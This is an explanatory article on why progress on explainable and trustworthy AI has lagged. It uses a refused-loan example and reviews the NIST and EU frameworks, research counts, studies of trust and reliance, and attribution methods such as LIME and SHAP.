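# Why progress on trustworthy and explainable AI has lagged behind its stated importance

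## What do "explainable" and "trustworthy" mean, and how far behind are they?

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of AI research and engineering that tries to give people correct, understandable reasons for what an AI system does. Trustworthy AI is the broader goal of building systems with properties, such as reliability, safety and fairness, that would justify relying on them. Governments, companies and researchers have been calling for both for about ten years, but the most capable systems remain largely opaque to the engineers who build them and to the people whose loans, diagnoses or job applications they help decide.

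### How a trained model ends up without reasons

A programmer who writes a lending program by hand writes the reasons for its decisions into the code. If the program refuses an applicant because one line rejects anybody whose debts exceed half a year's income, anyone who can read code can find that line.

Machine learning works differently. The lender collects records of past loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode) and the outcome, repaid or not. The model is a formula that turns the facts into a score between 0 and 1, and the formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, which usually start out random. Training software scores a batch of past borrowers and computes a penalty for each wrong or half-wrong score. With a score *s* and an outcome *y* (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not), the usual penalty is −[*y*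 ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)]. A borrower who did repay but got a score of 0.40 costs the model 0.92; at 0.45 the cost would have been 0.80. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the average penalty, and the software moves all of them a little that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of parameters, L is the average penalty, and η is the step size. The software repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

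Training produces a list of numbers, the parameters, and reasons play no part in choosing them. The penalty depends only on the gap between score and outcome, so two sets of parameters that predict repayment equally well count as equally good, even if one tracks the ability to pay and the other tracks a coincidence in the old records.

How much a person can learn from that list depends on the formula. In logistic regression, a statistical method, each fact about the borrower has one weight. The software multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. An extra thousand of debt lowers the sum by the same amount for every applicant, and a loan officer can read that amount from a table. A model whose workings people can read directly in this way is called inherently interpretable. A neural network passes the facts through many layers,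 each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them. A single weight in the middle of the network means nothing by itself, because its effect on the score depends on the other weights and on the applicant. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website, attributes the opacity of neural networks to their nonlinearity, many layers and very many parameters.

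People call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works. The phrase misleadingly suggests secrecy, when the lender may own every number in the model and still be unable to follow it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) includes an extreme example, in which someone with access to a network prints all its weights and all the intermediate values it computed for one applicant. The printout is in a sense a complete account of the decision, but unless the problem is trivial, nobody can use it.

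### The refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the lender's neural network estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.40. The lender approves applicants at 0.50 and above, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

Telling a loan applicant that she was turned down "because 0.40 is less than 0.50" may be true, but it doesn't help her. The explainability of the lender's system is the degree to which she, a loan officer, or a regulator can get understandable and correct reasons beyond that. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model itself works, and the word also covers research that seeks this understanding. Writers often swap the two terms, and Sheh and Monteath complain, with some justification, that the vocabulary has become overloaded because so many groups work on the topic. The terms differ because an engineer at the lender might understand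 the model fairly well while the applicant still gets a form letter.

Since nobody at the lender can tell the network's reasons by inspecting it, the lender will probably use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model. One common type is feature attribution, which credits each input with raising or lowering the output by some amount. Her explanation might start from the average applicant's score of 0.55, subtract 0.12 for her existing debts and 0.06 for her short time in the job, add 0.03 for her income, and arrive at 0.40. So the lender writes to tell her that her debts are too high.

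The letter's explanation is plausible, meaning convincing, because she has debts and everybody knows that lenders dislike them. It is also faithful only if it accurately reflects what the model computed. Suppose an engineer reruns the model with her debts halved and gets 0.41, then restores the debts, changes only her postcode and gets 0.57. The explanation was then plausible but unfaithful, although changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Misled by the letter, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts and then be refused again. She also never learns that she might have had grounds to contest the decision, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. The printout of all the weights would have the opposite problem, because it would be perfectly faithful but of no use to her.

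Sheh and Monteath give a reason to expect such failures. They argue that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and only one of them matches the process that produced the decision. They call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from that process, and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if an outside observer could have made it up from the inputs and outputs. The person who receives it may be unable to tell which kind it is, but they think this does not always matter. If a service robot surprises someone by taking the long way round a building, an explanation that the person readily accepts may serve better than the true one, as long as it fits what the robot does. Accident investigators and regulators need the true explanation. An applicant refused a loan seems to need it too, because she will act on what the lender tells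 her.

They also point out how little most explanations cover even when they are right. "Existing debts" identifies an input that mattered, but it doesn't show how the model used it, and therefore how far she would have to bring the debts down. It also doesn't show what in the old loan records led the model to penalise debt. Sheh and Monteath find that the research literature has largely forgotten explanations of that last kind, which trace a decision back to the training data. Such explanations would help the lender guess where else the model will go wrong.

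Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify relying on it. A well-written letter can raise the applicant's trust in the lender's model without changing the model. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a comment on the European Union's draft guidelines, says that trusting others arguably just means relying on them without being able, or needing, to check what they do. If so, the people who trust a system most will be the least likely to ask for an explanation of it.

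The lender should want appropriate reliance from its loan officers, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If this applicant would have repaid, an officer who accepts the model's score of 0.40 has relied on the model too much, however good the reasons given for the score sound.

### What two official bodies ask for

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out what an explainable system must do, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute. It opens with a story about one author's father, who had cancer and came to trust his treatment after his oncologist explained it clearly and answered his questions. The story shows why people want explanations. But the father's trust grew out of the doctor's manner,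 and the story gives no evidence either way on whether the treatment was good, so it illustrates the gap between trust and trustworthiness better than it illustrates the case for explanation.

The four principles are more careful than the story.

| Principle | What Phillips and colleagues require | For the refused applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process | She gets some statement of reasons, good or bad |
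| Meaningful | The intended recipient understands the explanation | She can follow the letter; a regulator may need a different one |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system gave the output, or how it works | Her debts really did lower the score |
| Knowledge limits | The system runs only under the conditions it was designed for, and only with enough confidence in its output | The system declines to score somebody unlike any past borrower |

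The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. Phillips and colleagues say that a system could satisfy both this principle and the "meaningful" principle and still give explanations that do not reflect how it works, so they add explanation accuracy to rule this out. Explanation accuracy is the same as faithfulness. "Meaningful" is close to plausibility but not identical, because the applicant might understand the letter and not believe it.

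Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. The lender could give a false reason for correctly refusing her, or accurately explain a mistaken refusal. In 2021, they write, researchers had standard measures of accuracy for decisions but were still developing them for explanations. The two middle principles can also conflict, since a detailed account may be accurate but hard for its reader to understand, while a short one may be clear but leave out most of what the system did. The report therefore lets the required level of detail vary with the audience. It also concedes that some AI systems may not need explanations.

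The European Union's expert group on AI started from the other end, with the question of what would make a whole system worth relying on. Its answer, in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), is that a system should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
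- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Explainability falls under the transparency requirement rather than having its own heading. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a guide to the ethics and law of data technologies, divides that requirement into traceability (documentation of the data and of the processes behind a decision), explainability and communication.

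The refused loan suggests that explainability is rightly listed as one part of trustworthiness among several, although the number of headings doesn't show how much each part matters. A faithful explanation would reveal the postcode's role, which would help people check whether the decision was fair and hold the lender accountable for it. It would not show that the lender obtained the applicant's data lawfully, that the model can withstand applicants who have learned to game it, or that a person with the power to reverse the decision will ever look at her file. A model could also pass all of those tests, and make few errors that fall evenly across groups, without anyone being able to say why it scored her at 0.40.

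Phillips and colleagues agree with the Europeans on this. They list explainability and interpretability among the characteristics that people have proposed for trustworthy systems, along with accuracy, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security, the mitigation of harmful bias, transparency, fairness and accountability. Their own "knowledge limits" principle looks more like a safety requirement than a requirement on explanations.

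A more important difference between the two documents than scope is that the Commission's summary of the transparency requirement has no equivalent of NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. The summary does require explanations to suit the person who receives them. A lender could therefore send every refused applicant a clear and friendly letter about debts, whether or not debts were the reason, and believe it had done its duty. The expert group's July 2020 checklist for applying the guidelines would not necessarily correct this, because it is a self-assessment.

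### The importance that officials and researchers claim for it

By the time of these two documents, DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already run a programme on explainable AI. Official demand for it has continued, although American policy has since turned sharply towards removing rules on AI. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan as a set of nonbinding goals with an emphasis on speed and deregulation. The plan nonetheless has a section on investing in interpretability, control and robustness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* puts that call for investment at the heart of the plan, which is generous, since much of the plan concerns faster adoption, manufacturing and scientific data.

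Researchers have grown more worried over the same period. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, published in June 2024, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles beneath them. He treated this gap largely as a source of new questions and energy for the field. Two years later, he and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, returned to it in a more worried editorial in the journal *Science*. According to Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can't keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026), they warned that AI systems are starting to outrun human understanding just as they become part of everyday life. They added that the systems are meanwhile getting better at modelling human behaviour.

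People who build the systems say much the same. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* describes a growing dependence on tools whose reasoning nobody can verify, and names Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, among those troubled by their own lack of insight. Companies that only use AI also name explainability as a risk in surveys. These statements are easy to make, and none of them is a measurement.

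### Measuring the lag

The best available count of research effort comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The report searched the papers accepted by six leading conferences for keywords related to "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. It found 329 such papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025.

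The conferences accepted 405 papers on transparency and explainability in 2025, roughly three times the earliest figure on the chart, which is 134 and most probably for 2020. Nearly all of that growth came by 2023, when the count reached 393. It fell to 355 in 2024, and the 2025 total was only slightly above the 2023 one. Papers on security and safety rose from 276 to 641 between 2023 and 2025.

Even the rise in the total is smaller than it looks, because the conferences have grown. At the four general ones (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), responsible-AI papers made up about 8% of everything accepted in 2025. Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019, apart from a fall at AAAI from around 13% in 2024. If explainability makes up the same share of responsible-AI papers at those four conferences as in the whole count, roughly one accepted paper in fifty is about it. These figures are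 rough, because keyword searches are imprecise and one paper can count under several subtopics, but they are good enough to rule out the idea that a decade of official concern moved the field's attention towards explanation.

Capability has a better measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, about a sixtyfold increase. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to a fifth, which would still leave an increase of about fiftyfold. By May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version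 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

Between 2023 and 2025 the time horizon grew some fiftyfold, while the yearly number of papers on transparency and explainability went from 393 to 405. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the lag, because a time horizon measures what models can do, whereas a paper count measures how much work researchers put in. The count also includes papers showing that an earlier method fails. A field could publish 400 papers a year and learn almost nothing, or publish one that explained how every neural network in use works. Comparing growth rates would remove the difference in units between minutes and papers, but not this problem.

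A fair comparison would also need a measure of results for explanation, such as the share of refusals like the applicant's for which the lender can give a reason that passes an independent check, measured the same way in 2019 and 2025. Nobody has these figures. Stanford HAI states that the standardised data needed to track progress over time do not exist for explainability, fairness or privacy. The closest available measure is an index of how much AI companies disclose about their models, on which the average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 40 in 2025. But a company could disclose everything about its training data and computing power without knowing why its model refused someone a loan.

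Developers' published test results do not fill this gap. Stanford HAI looked for the leading models' scores on nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks and found most of them missing, although nearly all the developers report scores on standard capability tests. The nine benchmarks cover areas such as bias, factual accuracy, and resistance to misuse and manipulation, but none tests whether an explanation is correct.

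## Does explaining a system make it trustworthy?

People who call for explainable AI usually expect it to make AI trustworthy. That expectation mixes three claims. For a model that advises loan officers, the trust claim is that explanations make officers and applicants more willing to rely on the model. The reliance claim is that explanations make officers better at accepting the model's good advice and rejecting its bad advice. The repair claim is that explanations show engineers what is wrong with the model, so they can fix it.

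Claims about trust, reliance and repair need different evidence. A questionnaire is enough to test whether explanations increase trust. To test whether they help people rely on a model only when they should, researchers need decisions with known right answers, and they have to count the model's good and bad advice separately. To test whether explanations help engineers repair a model, researchers need to compare its errors before and after the repair. An explanation can also lower trust while helping with repair. If it shows that a model marked a loan applicant down for her postcode, the loan officer will probably trust the model less, and should, but the engineer now knows what to fix.

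### Do explanations raise trust?

The claim that explaining a system makes people trust it is so common that Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, named it the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis. They quote a dozen papers that assert it with little hedging, then compare it with the results of psychological experiments. Some experiments found that explanations raised trust. But in one study too much information eroded trust, in another an explanation either made no difference or lowered it, and in a third healthcare workers thought automated scheduling was no fairer when it came with an explanation. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, reports that many of the papers assumed explainability would build trust, although their evidence was unclear about when it does, and that few asked whether the explanations were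 accurate.

Kästner and colleagues think the mixed results are easy to account for. People who already trust a system completely cannot trust it more, and an explanation may be too hard to understand or may reveal a real fault. In an essay, Atf and Lewis, who study trust in AI, add that people may take an explanation for an attempt to manipulate them. When an explanation reveals a real fault, the fall in trust is a success. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, makes the same point, that explanations can help show people when not to trust a prediction.

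For *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mention both explainability and trust, and kept 90 studies from 1,305 results. Across these studies, the correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. The abstract calls the relationship moderate, but the results section calls it weak, which is correct by the scale Atf and Lewis use.

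The studies' results also varied widely, and chance does not account for about 78% of that variation. If the reported spread is accurate, the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from roughly zero to just under 0.4, so the average is of little use for predicting what will happen at any one lender.

Even the average deserves some caution. The selection rules excluded purely qualitative studies, yet Atf and Lewis describe 30 of the 90 as having measured trust with interviews and observation. A correlation also doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust, since people who like a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy. And because the outcome is trust, whether or not the system deserved it, a study in which explanations led people to trust a bad model would raise the correlation.

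### Trust that depends on the system's quality

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes deserved from undeserved trust. In its account, a person trusts a model to do something specific, called a contract, such as "get most decisions right" or "not discriminate by race". A person can sensibly trust a model with one of these and not the other. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The loan officer is vulnerable because a bad score can leave her with a borrower who defaults.

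Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to check:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how good the model really is, for instance by damaging it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust in a model changes when its reliability changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose a lender secretly scrambled its model's scores for a week and the loan officers went on accepting them at the usual rate. Their trust would then have come from something other than the model's reliability, such as a well-designed screen or a fluent paragraph of reasons. Such trust can be unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because the officers would be right to trust it only by luck.

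Jacovi and colleagues' definition makes a lot of research on trust look weak. Under this definition, a participant isn't trusting the model if nothing bad can happen to her or if she already knows the answer, even if she says on a questionnaire that she trusts it. They looked at seven language datasets commonly used in research on explanations and judged that only two or three involved enough work and high enough stakes for trust to be a meaningful question.

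They also distinguish two ways to earn warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the model actually reached its answer and seeing that this matches what one already regards as sound reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when someone trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations mainly serve intrinsic trust, and tests or a track record serve extrinsic trust, so in this account explanation is only one way to earn trust.

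A loan officer can judge a model's reasoning only as well as she understands lending, which is a weakness of intrinsic trust. If she is sure that debts predict default, she will approve of a model that penalises debts. If the model has instead picked up a real pattern she has never heard of, its explanations will look wrong to her and she will trust it less.

Explanations can nonetheless help people without any change to the model, as an example from Jacovi and colleagues shows. Suppose a model is right half the time, and an explanation reveals that it is right for 45 of 50 long-standing customers but only 5 of 50 new ones. An officer who knows this can follow the model for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and get 90 of 100 decisions right.

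Kästner and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about explanations by defining trustworthiness differently. They consider a system trustworthy to a given person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. The same cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who doesn't. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist the missing justification. Explanations can therefore add to trustworthiness even when they don't increase trust, and Kästner and colleagues advise designers to aim for trustworthiness, which they can control better than people's attitudes.

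They acknowledge that this is a theoretical point, not an experimental one. It is partly true by definition, because the meaning of "trustworthy" already includes what the person can justify believing. They also use an "internalist" notion of justification, which roughly means that only what is accessible to the person's own mind counts. A false explanation that the oncologist had no way of detecting might therefore justify her belief as well as a true one would, so engineers who follow the advice should make sure their explanations are accurate.

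Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, offer a different defense of the claim that explanations contribute to trust. Like AlgorithmWatch, they take trust to mean reliance without constant checking, and they link explanations to whether people are justified in checking less. This seems right about what a good explanation could do. The danger is that people may also stop checking when an explanation gives them no good reason to.

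### Counting correct decisions

A small calculation shows how far trust and good decisions can diverge. Suppose the lender's model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two possible decisions, an officer who rejects a recommendation gets the case right if the model was wrong and wrong if the model was right.

Without explanations, the officer accepts 90% of the right recommendations and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, which make all the advice sound better, she accepts 95% of the right recommendations but rejects only 20% of the wrong ones. With explanations that reveal errors, she also accepts 95% of the right recommendations, and rejects 70% of the wrong ones.

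| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Explanations that reveal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 82 | 92 | 82 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 80 | 90 |

Persuasive explanations raise acceptance from 82 cases to 92 but lower the number of correct decisions from 82 to 80. The officer now gets exactly as many cases right as the model would on its own, so she contributes nothing, yet a lender that measured only acceptance would think the explanations had worked very well. Explanations that reveal errors produce eight more correct decisions than having no explanations, but total acceptance stays at 82, so a researcher who measured only acceptance would conclude that they had no effect.

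The general rule is

correct decisions = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

where *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the share of right advice that the officer accepts, and *r* is the share of wrong advice that she rejects. Compared with no explanations, the persuasive ones raise *a* by 5 points and lower *r* by 30. At *p* = 0.80 the gain is 4 cases in 100 and the loss is 6.

With a better model the same explanations would help. The balance tips when *p* passes about 0.86. At 0.95 the officer gets about 91 cases right with persuasive explanations and 88 without any. So an experiment with a weak model and one with a strong model can reach opposite verdicts on an identical explanation, and neither need have made a mistake. (At 0.95, though, the lender would do better still by ignoring the officer, because the model alone gets 95 right. This calculation also treats all errors as equally bad,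 which an applicant wrongly refused might dispute.)

### What happened in the experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) challenges the claim that explanations help people rely on models appropriately. In preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either few or many inputs and whose inner workings were either visible or hidden. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped. Those who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

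The explanation in this experiment was the model itself, so it was necessarily faithful. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can mislead people even when they are true.

Bansal and colleagues tested the reliance claim in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate and could in principle make up for each other's errors. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the model's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, which matches the persuasive column of the table.

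Vasconcelos and colleagues got a better result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. They assumed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit. Explanations didn't help much with easy mazes, since people could check the answer without them. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, people accepted less of the wrong advice.

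Explanations suit mazes unusually well because a person can see when the suggested path runs through a wall. With the refused applicant's letter, an officer who reads that debts lowered the score by 0.12 cannot tell from this whether the applicant would have repaid. An explanation seems to help when it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. A feature attribution is at best an accurate description of the model, so someone who wants to know whether the model is right about the applicant still has to work that out separately.

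Explanations written by language models fit the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model gave supporting details for its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check. Self-contradiction is normally a flaw, but it helped here, so training models to write smoother explanations could make people rely more on wrong answers.

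*Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025) comes closest to the case of the refused loan. Participants submitted made-up loan applications to a system that used feature attribution together with text from a small language model, and varied their income or other details to see what changed. The study had only seven participants, drawn from the researcher's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, so it is weak evidence about people in general. One participant complained that an explanation did not match what the system had done. Participants could look for such mismatches by changing their applications, which real applicants usually can't do because they get only one decision and one letter.

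Pooled results don't support the reliance claim. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The results were worst for tasks in which people choose between given options, as a loan officer does. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference. The pooled figure can't show whether some explanations behaved like the persuasive ones in the table and others like those that reveal errors, or whether most did nothing, because we would expect an average near zero in either case.

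Experiments of this kind mostly recruit ordinary people for short tasks with little at stake. Professionals might check more carefully because their mistakes have worse consequences, or less carefully because they have many other cases to handle. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that explanations generally improve reliance. There is weaker evidence that they help when a person can use them to catch an error quickly and has a reason to check.

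Static explanations may be the wrong kind to offer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, cites an analysis of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021. Most of the systems gave shallow information about the output. Those that let people explore and adapt the explanation improved understanding the most but were the rarest.

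### Relying on tests instead

Doctors already depend on treatments that nobody can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes and then replies to an argument that the philosopher Alex John London based on this fact in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and London noted that why it works was still uncertain. Careful observation of results was enough to justify these treatments.

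London also distrusts explanations because medicine has a poor record with them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the breast and much surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this easily understood theory was wrong. London thinks that where causal knowledge is patchy, a test of whether something works is worth more than an explanation of why. If a hospital picks a simpler diagnostic model that misses more cancers, some patients will die as a result. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence of an offsetting benefit, "a lethal prejudice". He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has been tested, and hospitals to keep checking it in use.

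This is a strong argument, and the experiments strengthen it by removing the easy reply that explanations at least help doctors use the model better. Patients may also agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Afroogh and colleagues similarly recommend that experts verify a system's outputs instead of trying to explain a black box after the fact.

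Hatherley and colleagues answer that a patient benefits from what the doctor does, and the doctor may ignore the machine. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes, and more often if they find it opaque. The reliance formula shows how this could matter. Suppose a black box is right in 90 cases out of 100, but doctors accept only 80% of its right advice and reject half of its wrong advice. They make 77 correct decisions. If a simpler model is right in only 80 cases, but doctors accept 90% of its right advice and again reject half of its wrong advice, they make 82.

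So a less accurate model can produce better outcomes. Trials would have to show whether it does in actual hospitals, and Hatherley and colleagues don't offer one. They point out that even the most accurate medical systems lack evidence of benefits to patients. Interpretable systems lack it too, so for now their argument shows that London's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion.

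The more serious reply to London is that a test covers only the conditions under which it was run. Suppose the lender tries its model on 1,000 past applicants and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of no failures in 1,000 cases would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. But this holds only if future applicants come from the same population as past ones. After a recession, or once applicants have learned which answers raise the score, the 1,000 successes are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

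According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test can justify trust in a model only if the test cases have correct labels and resemble the cases the model will be used on, conditions don't change too much afterwards, and the score measures what people care about. For instance, a high average score doesn't show that a model is fair. According to Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, nobody has a clear way to judge when the test evidence for a model is sufficient and varied enough. They worry about this because alterations too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's output, and because networks sometimes get the right answers by using an accidental clue in the data.

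London can reply that medicine has this problem too, since patients in the clinic differ from patients in trials, and that restricting a system to its tested task is meant to deal with it. This may well be enough for a system that reads one type of scan, because testers can make a fairly good list of the cameras, diseases and patient groups it will have to handle. The restriction is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose users will ask it things no tester thought of.

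### Finding faults that tests miss

Explaining a model can reveal problems that testing misses. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and scored those with asthma as safer than average. The records showed this pattern because hospitals typically sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A test on held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital had used the scores to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

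London instead argues that the model correctly predicted deaths *given* the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for another decision without testing it on that decision. He is right about the mistake, but somebody has to notice that the decision is different. A doctor who sees "asthma lowers risk" in the model's workings will probably ask why, which leads to the test the hospital should have run.

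This is the repair claim, and it requires less of explanations than the other two claims do. The reader is an engineer or specialist who, unlike an officer with a queue, has time to investigate. She can treat a suspicious explanation as a lead and follow it up by experiment. Kästner and colleagues note that developers often use explanation methods for debugging, and Afroogh and colleagues, who harshly criticize most of the field's ambitions, accept that the methods are useful for this.

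An explanation doesn't fix a model by itself, though. If the lender's engineer finds the postcode effect and deletes the postcode, the retrained model may reproduce most of the effect using the applicant's bank branch. She has to test again on the comparison that the explanation brought to her attention. The gain in reliability comes from explanation and testing together, and there is no gain if the lender finds the fault and ships the model anyway.

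The repair claim also depends heavily on faithfulness. An engineer who gets a false explanation may spend weeks fixing something that works, or see a list of sensible inputs and stop looking for faults. Schuster and Boge therefore want evidence about explanation methods before anyone relies on their output. A single method should give consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases, and different methods should agree. Agreement wouldn't be proof, they add, because all the methods could be wrong in the same way.

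## Why do the standard explanation methods disagree and mislead?

An engineer looking for faults in the lender's model will probably begin with LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, three of the most popular feature attribution methods. Each divides the model's score among the inputs, but they can divide the same score differently, and even SHAP by itself can produce opposite results for the same input of the same applicant. Much of this inconsistency comes from choices the engineer must make before running the software.

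For simplicity, suppose the model uses only income and debts and still gives the refused applicant a score of 0.40. An attribution method requires the score the model would have given without one of those facts. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes other applicants' values. To hide the applicant's debts, it keeps her income, pairs it with every other applicant's debts, runs the model on each pair and averages the scores. Suppose the average is 0.70 with only her income, 0.30 with only her debts, and 0.50 with neither.

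Taken separately, her income adds 0.20 and her debts subtract 0.20. If these effects added up, she would score 0.50, but she scores 0.40. The missing 0.10 comes from the combination of the two, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either one.

### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works as follows:

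1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts switched off. LIME deletes the words or greys out the patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
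5. Pick a few important parts and fit a linear model *g* to the scores *f* of the copies, by minimising the sum of weight × (*f* − *g*)².

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

In the loan example, we can use the four average scores in place of LIME's copies. If each hidden fact halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives income +0.13 and debts −0.27. With equal weights the numbers are +0.15 and −0.25, and if only the nearest copies count they approach +0.10 and −0.30. So the answer depends on σ, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb. The linear model also doesn't quite reproduce the score it is meant to explain, giving the applicant 0.41 with the halved weights.

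Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged some of LIME's limits. A model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain it. And if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to chance variation in the random copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

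### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The software reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the average score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

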